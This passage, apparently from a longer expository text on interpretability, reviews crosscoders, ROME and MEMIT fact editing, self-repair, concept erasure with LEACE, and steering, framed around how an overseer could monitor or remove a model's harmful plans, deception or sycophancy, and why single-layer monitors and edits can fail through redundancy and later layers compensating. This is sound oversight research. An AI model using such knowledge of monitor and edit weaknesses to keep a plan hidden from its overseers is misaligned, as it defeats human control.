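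A crosscoder feature that helps rebuild many layers may still depend on only a few of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured this in *fmxcoders* by setting one layer's input to zero at a time and recording how much each feature's strength changed. They then divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. If zeroing three layers separately changes a feature by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and zeroing any other layer has no effect, the result is 2. For crosscoders on eight layers, the average was about 2, although the features' weights were spread almost evenly across the layers.

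Demou and colleagues treat features' reliance on few layers as a failure of the crosscoder, and such features did tend to track superficial patterns such as digits. But redundancy would also produce this reliance. If eight streams carry the same information, a feature can detect it by reading one or two of them. Their remedy hides random layers during training and restricts how the weights can vary across layers. This roughly doubles the average number of layers a feature relies on and cuts reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. However, hiding layers favors features that rely on many of them, so the wider spread is weak evidence about how the model itself distributes a concept.

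These dictionaries take far more computation than probes. Lawson and colleagues estimate that training one on L layers takes about as much computation as training L ordinary SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large budgets, a crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss, though it described all the layers with fewer active features. Each crosscoder feature is in effect a concatenated linear probe followed by a ReLU, so computing F features across L layers of width d takes 2FLd operations per token. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 16,384 features, that is about 16 billion operations per token, twice as many as running Gemma 3 4B. An overseer could use a dictionary to discover which concepts matter and then monitor only a few of its features, which would take little computation.

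### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to test directly whether deeper models make single-layer monitors less reliable. *Relative Representations* comes closest because it compares one layer with all layers on the same model and data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model depth.

A direct test would start with models of different depths, say 16, 32 and 64 layers, with the same training data and about the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues trained models of this kind for *DepthBench*, though not to study monitoring. Researchers would train the same type of probe on one, two, six and all layers of each model, using the same examples and tokens. They would choose the best single layer on separate data and compress the inputs so that every probe had the same number of weights. The probes should predict a conclusion that the model has to work out, such as the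 unstated result of a calculation, because a probe can often recognize a dangerous topic from the words alone.

If greater depth makes single layers less reliable, the advantage of reading all layers over reading one, at a fixed false-positive rate, should be larger in the 64-layer model than in the 16-layer one. If the advantage is the same in both, reading more layers may still improve a monitor, but not because the network is deeper.

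## Edits and steering at one layer

An edit at one layer succeeds only if its effect lasts through every later layer. Suppose an overseer deletes a plan from the residual stream at layer 38 of a 60-layer model. Layer 39 may recompute the plan from the same facts, or attention may copy it from an earlier token. This redundancy makes the plan harder to remove, though it also gives a probe more chances to find it, since a probe can succeed at any one layer.

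Much of the research on edits concerns facts, because it is easy to check whether a model now places the Space Needle in Paris.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the kind of test that picked out two groups of layers in Pythia 12B for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restores one stream at a time from a normal run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

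```
effect of a stream = P(Seattle, noise, stream restored) − P(Seattle, noise)
```

In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

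They tested this by rewriting facts in a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix W as a lookup table. The vector that enters W is a key representing the subject, and the vector that comes out is a value holding facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes these steps:

1. Average the key at the last token of "The Space Needle" over texts that begin with different random words. Call the result k*.
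2. Search for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*:

```
new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ        Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)
```

The matrix C records which directions are common among keys in ordinary text. If C were the identity matrix and every key had length 1, a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.2 with k* would receive a fifth of the change meant for the Space Needle. C⁻¹ limits such side effects by turning the update away from directions that many keys share.

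Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one on essentially all edited prompts and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

These scores measure only which of two answers is more probable. On average, the new answer was more probable by 98 percentage points with the original wording but by only 63 with rephrased prompts, so rephrasing weakened the edit more than one would infer from the 96.4% score.

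### Spreading an edit over six layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. For each fact it first finds a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the stream after layer 8. It then works upward, and each layer supplies part of the remaining gap:

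```
share for layer l = (z − current stream after layer 8) / (8 − l + 1)
```

MEMIT updates layers 3 through 8 in order. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every update works exactly, each layer closes a sixth of the original gap. MEMIT recomputes the streams after each update because a change at layer 3 alters the inputs of the layers above.

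This table shows accuracy after 10,000 edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT edits more layers than ROME, and it also solved for all 10,000 facts together, while ROME made 10,000 successive changes to the same matrix. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed the second difference by applying MEMIT one edit at a time too. MEMIT still damaged GPT-J more gradually than ROME did, although some of its edits failed. The paper conjectures that forcing the whole change into one layer makes the model less stable because the model stores each fact in several layers.

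### Rephrased questions and further steps

CounterFact's rephrased prompts keep the subject's exact name, so they produce nearly the same key. They don't test whether the model can use the new fact when a question leaves out the name.

Suppose someone edits the Space Needle's location and then asks which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair. The model has to identify the tower before it can recall the city. If it identifies the tower above the edited layer, the edited matrix never receives the Space Needle's key, and the model may still answer "Seattle", even if the edit passes every rephrasing test. MEMIT's edits to GPT-J end at 29% of its depth, while unspoken concepts in Sonnet 4.5 became readable only from about 38%. If GPT-J is similar, a subject that the model has to infer would often appear too late for the edit to apply.

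A question that names the Space Needle and asks for its country is easier, because later layers can start from the new city. Meng and colleagues saw edits spread this way to some extent in longer texts. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had affected related statements, but the model made up the details. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city that follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

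### Where tracing points and where edits work

If tracing finds the layers that hold a fact, those layers should be the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

```
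success = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)
```

Average edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example at layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

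Edits worked almost everywhere, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts and similar subjects. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what several others add. Tracing is still useful when averaged over many facts, which is how ROME's default layer in GPT-J was chosen, but using it to choose a different layer for each fact doesn't help. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, uses ROME at a default layer and skips tracing.

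For an overseer, this means that a successful edit at layer 20 is weak evidence that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

### When later layers make up for a loss

Removing a contribution differs from inserting an answer because later layers may respond to the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured this self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the leading token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes once the later layers have responded.

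In an invented example, an attention layer adds 2.0 to a token's logit, and an overseer removes that contribution:

| Step | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| The overseer removes the layer's contribution | −2.0 |
| A later attention layer adds more than before | +0.9 |
| A late MLP that was lowering the token lowers it less | +0.5 |
| Final change | −0.6 |

```
self-repair = total change − direct change = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4
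```

If the token started at 80%, it falls to 69% instead of 35%. An overseer who looked only at the output would estimate the layer's contribution at less than a third of its true size.

The later layers in this example make up for 70% of the loss, about what McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers of their model. Attention did more of the compensating when they removed earlier layers, and MLPs did almost all of it by layer 23.

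*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when researchers remove a single attention head, how much later components compensate for the loss varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes these components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right token better without the head. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An overseer therefore couldn't prevent repair by switching off the same few neurons every time.

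Part of the repair needs no response from any later layer, because it comes from the rescaling in the final normalization. If S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after the removal:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
```

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the factor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the 2% rescaling adds back about 0.3.

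This kind of repair is a side effect of the architecture. Other cases may arise because the information that triggers a computation is still in the residual stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair* suggests that one head may perform a task and write a signal that it is done, which keeps a later head with the same ability inactive. Removing the first head would also remove the signal, so the later head would perform the task instead. Similarly, if an overseer disabled the component that acts on a harmful goal but left the goal in the stream, another component could act on it.

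ROME largely avoids self-repair on the prompts it optimizes for. It runs all the later layers while optimizing v*, so the vector it finds still has its effect after those layers respond to the edit.

### Layers that oppose the one before

Later layers also counteract one another when no one has edited or steered the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs averaged about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. It was absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, the family on which Meng and colleagues first tested ROME.

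To check that one layer responds to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was shrunk. Along many of the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer subtracted about as much as the first had added, while along others it added roughly half that amount. By this estimate, an edit that adds 2 units to the stream would leave almost nothing one layer later in the first case and about 3 units in the second.

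This opposition could explain why steering, which adds a chosen direction to the stream while the model runs, sometimes needs very large additions. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which effective steering required up to ten times a feature's highest normal value. They found that the opposition starts to weaken once a layer's output is more than doubled, but they didn't test whether it causes weak steering to fail.

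### Erasing a concept at one layer or at every layer

Concept erasure tries to delete one kind of information from the stream and leave the rest intact. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector, with performance measured by the usual convex losses. The method therefore equalizes the averages, using the smallest change that does so:

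```
erased h = h − U⁻¹ P U (h − average h)
```

U rescales the stream so that all directions vary equally and independently, P picks out the directions in which the class averages differ, and U⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

Harmful and harmless cases can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose the stream has one dimension, h, and every harmless case has the value 0, while three quarters of the harmful cases have the value 1 and the rest have −3. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but ranking the cases by h gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC in general. An MLP in the next layer can compute ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), which is 0 for every harmless case and at least 1 for every harmful one. A linear probe after that layer can then separate the two perfectly.

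*LEACE* reports experiments that erase information from one layer and from every layer. The one-layer experiments erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, even though earlier work found that probes read parts of speech best at lower layers.

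To erase the concept everywhere, the researchers used a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the altered stream and fits the next eraser there. Erasers fitted separately on the normal model might fail, because each erasure changes what the layers above receive. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

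| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased at every layer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased at every layer | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did little harm, so these models depend heavily on information about parts of speech. But erasing that information made both Pythia models in the table predict worse than guessing from token frequency. Losing grammatical information shouldn't by itself do that much damage, so some of it probably comes from giving layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

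The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so comparing them can't show how much more erasing a concept at every layer achieves than erasing it at one. Parts of speech affect nearly every prediction, so scrubbing a narrower concept, such as an intention to deceive, might do less damage, though it might also be harder to complete.

### Steering early and detecting late

Bajwa and Poesio compared the best layers for steering and detection in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. To steer, they added a multiple of the difference between two averages:

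```
steered h = h + c × (average h with the behaviour − average h without it)
```

With c = 1, the average example without the behaviour moves exactly onto the average example with it. They then asked the model whether the behaviour was present in a transcript and measured how far steering moved its answer towards "yes". If the probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is −0.8 for ordinary transcripts and 0.6 for real high-stakes ones, steering that raises −0.8 to −0.1 has closed half the gap. They tested each layer separately and chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect:

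| Behaviour | Best steering block | Best detection layer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 11–15 | 12 |
| High-stakes situations | 6–10 | 20 |
| Sycophancy | 6–10 | 19 |

For high-stakes prompts, the detection layer is ten layers above the top of the steering block. A probe works better after the model has combined the details of a situation, but a steering vector has to be added before later layers use that information. This test added the vector only to the transcript's tokens, so attention in the layers above had to carry the change to where the model answered. Similarly, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's swap of "Italy" for "France" changed the answer when made early in the stack but not in the top third. A direction at layer 20 may reliably indicate high stakes and still have little influence on the answer if earlier layers have already passed on the information the model needs.

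Deception doesn't show the same gap, perhaps because the model processes the instruction to deceive before it replies. However, probes at layers up to 20 detected deception almost as well.

The best steering block here is the best one for changing the model's judgement of a transcript, which may not be the best one for changing its behaviour. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes with c = 2 moved the judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap. When the model wrote replies under the same steering, another model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. Bajwa and Poesio measured replies only at the chosen blocks, so steering at a different block might have changed the replies more.

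Stronger steering can also make the text less coherent. With one sycophancy direction, increasing c from 0.5 to 1 raised the behaviour rating to 9.71 but lowered the coherence rating from 9.67 to 2.88.

All these tests were attempts to produce a behaviour in examples that lacked it. An overseer would more often want to suppress a behaviour that is already present, and the later layers may then still contain the information needed to restore it. Gurnee and colleagues made their concept swaps over a band of layers, which leaves fewer layers that could restore the original concept.
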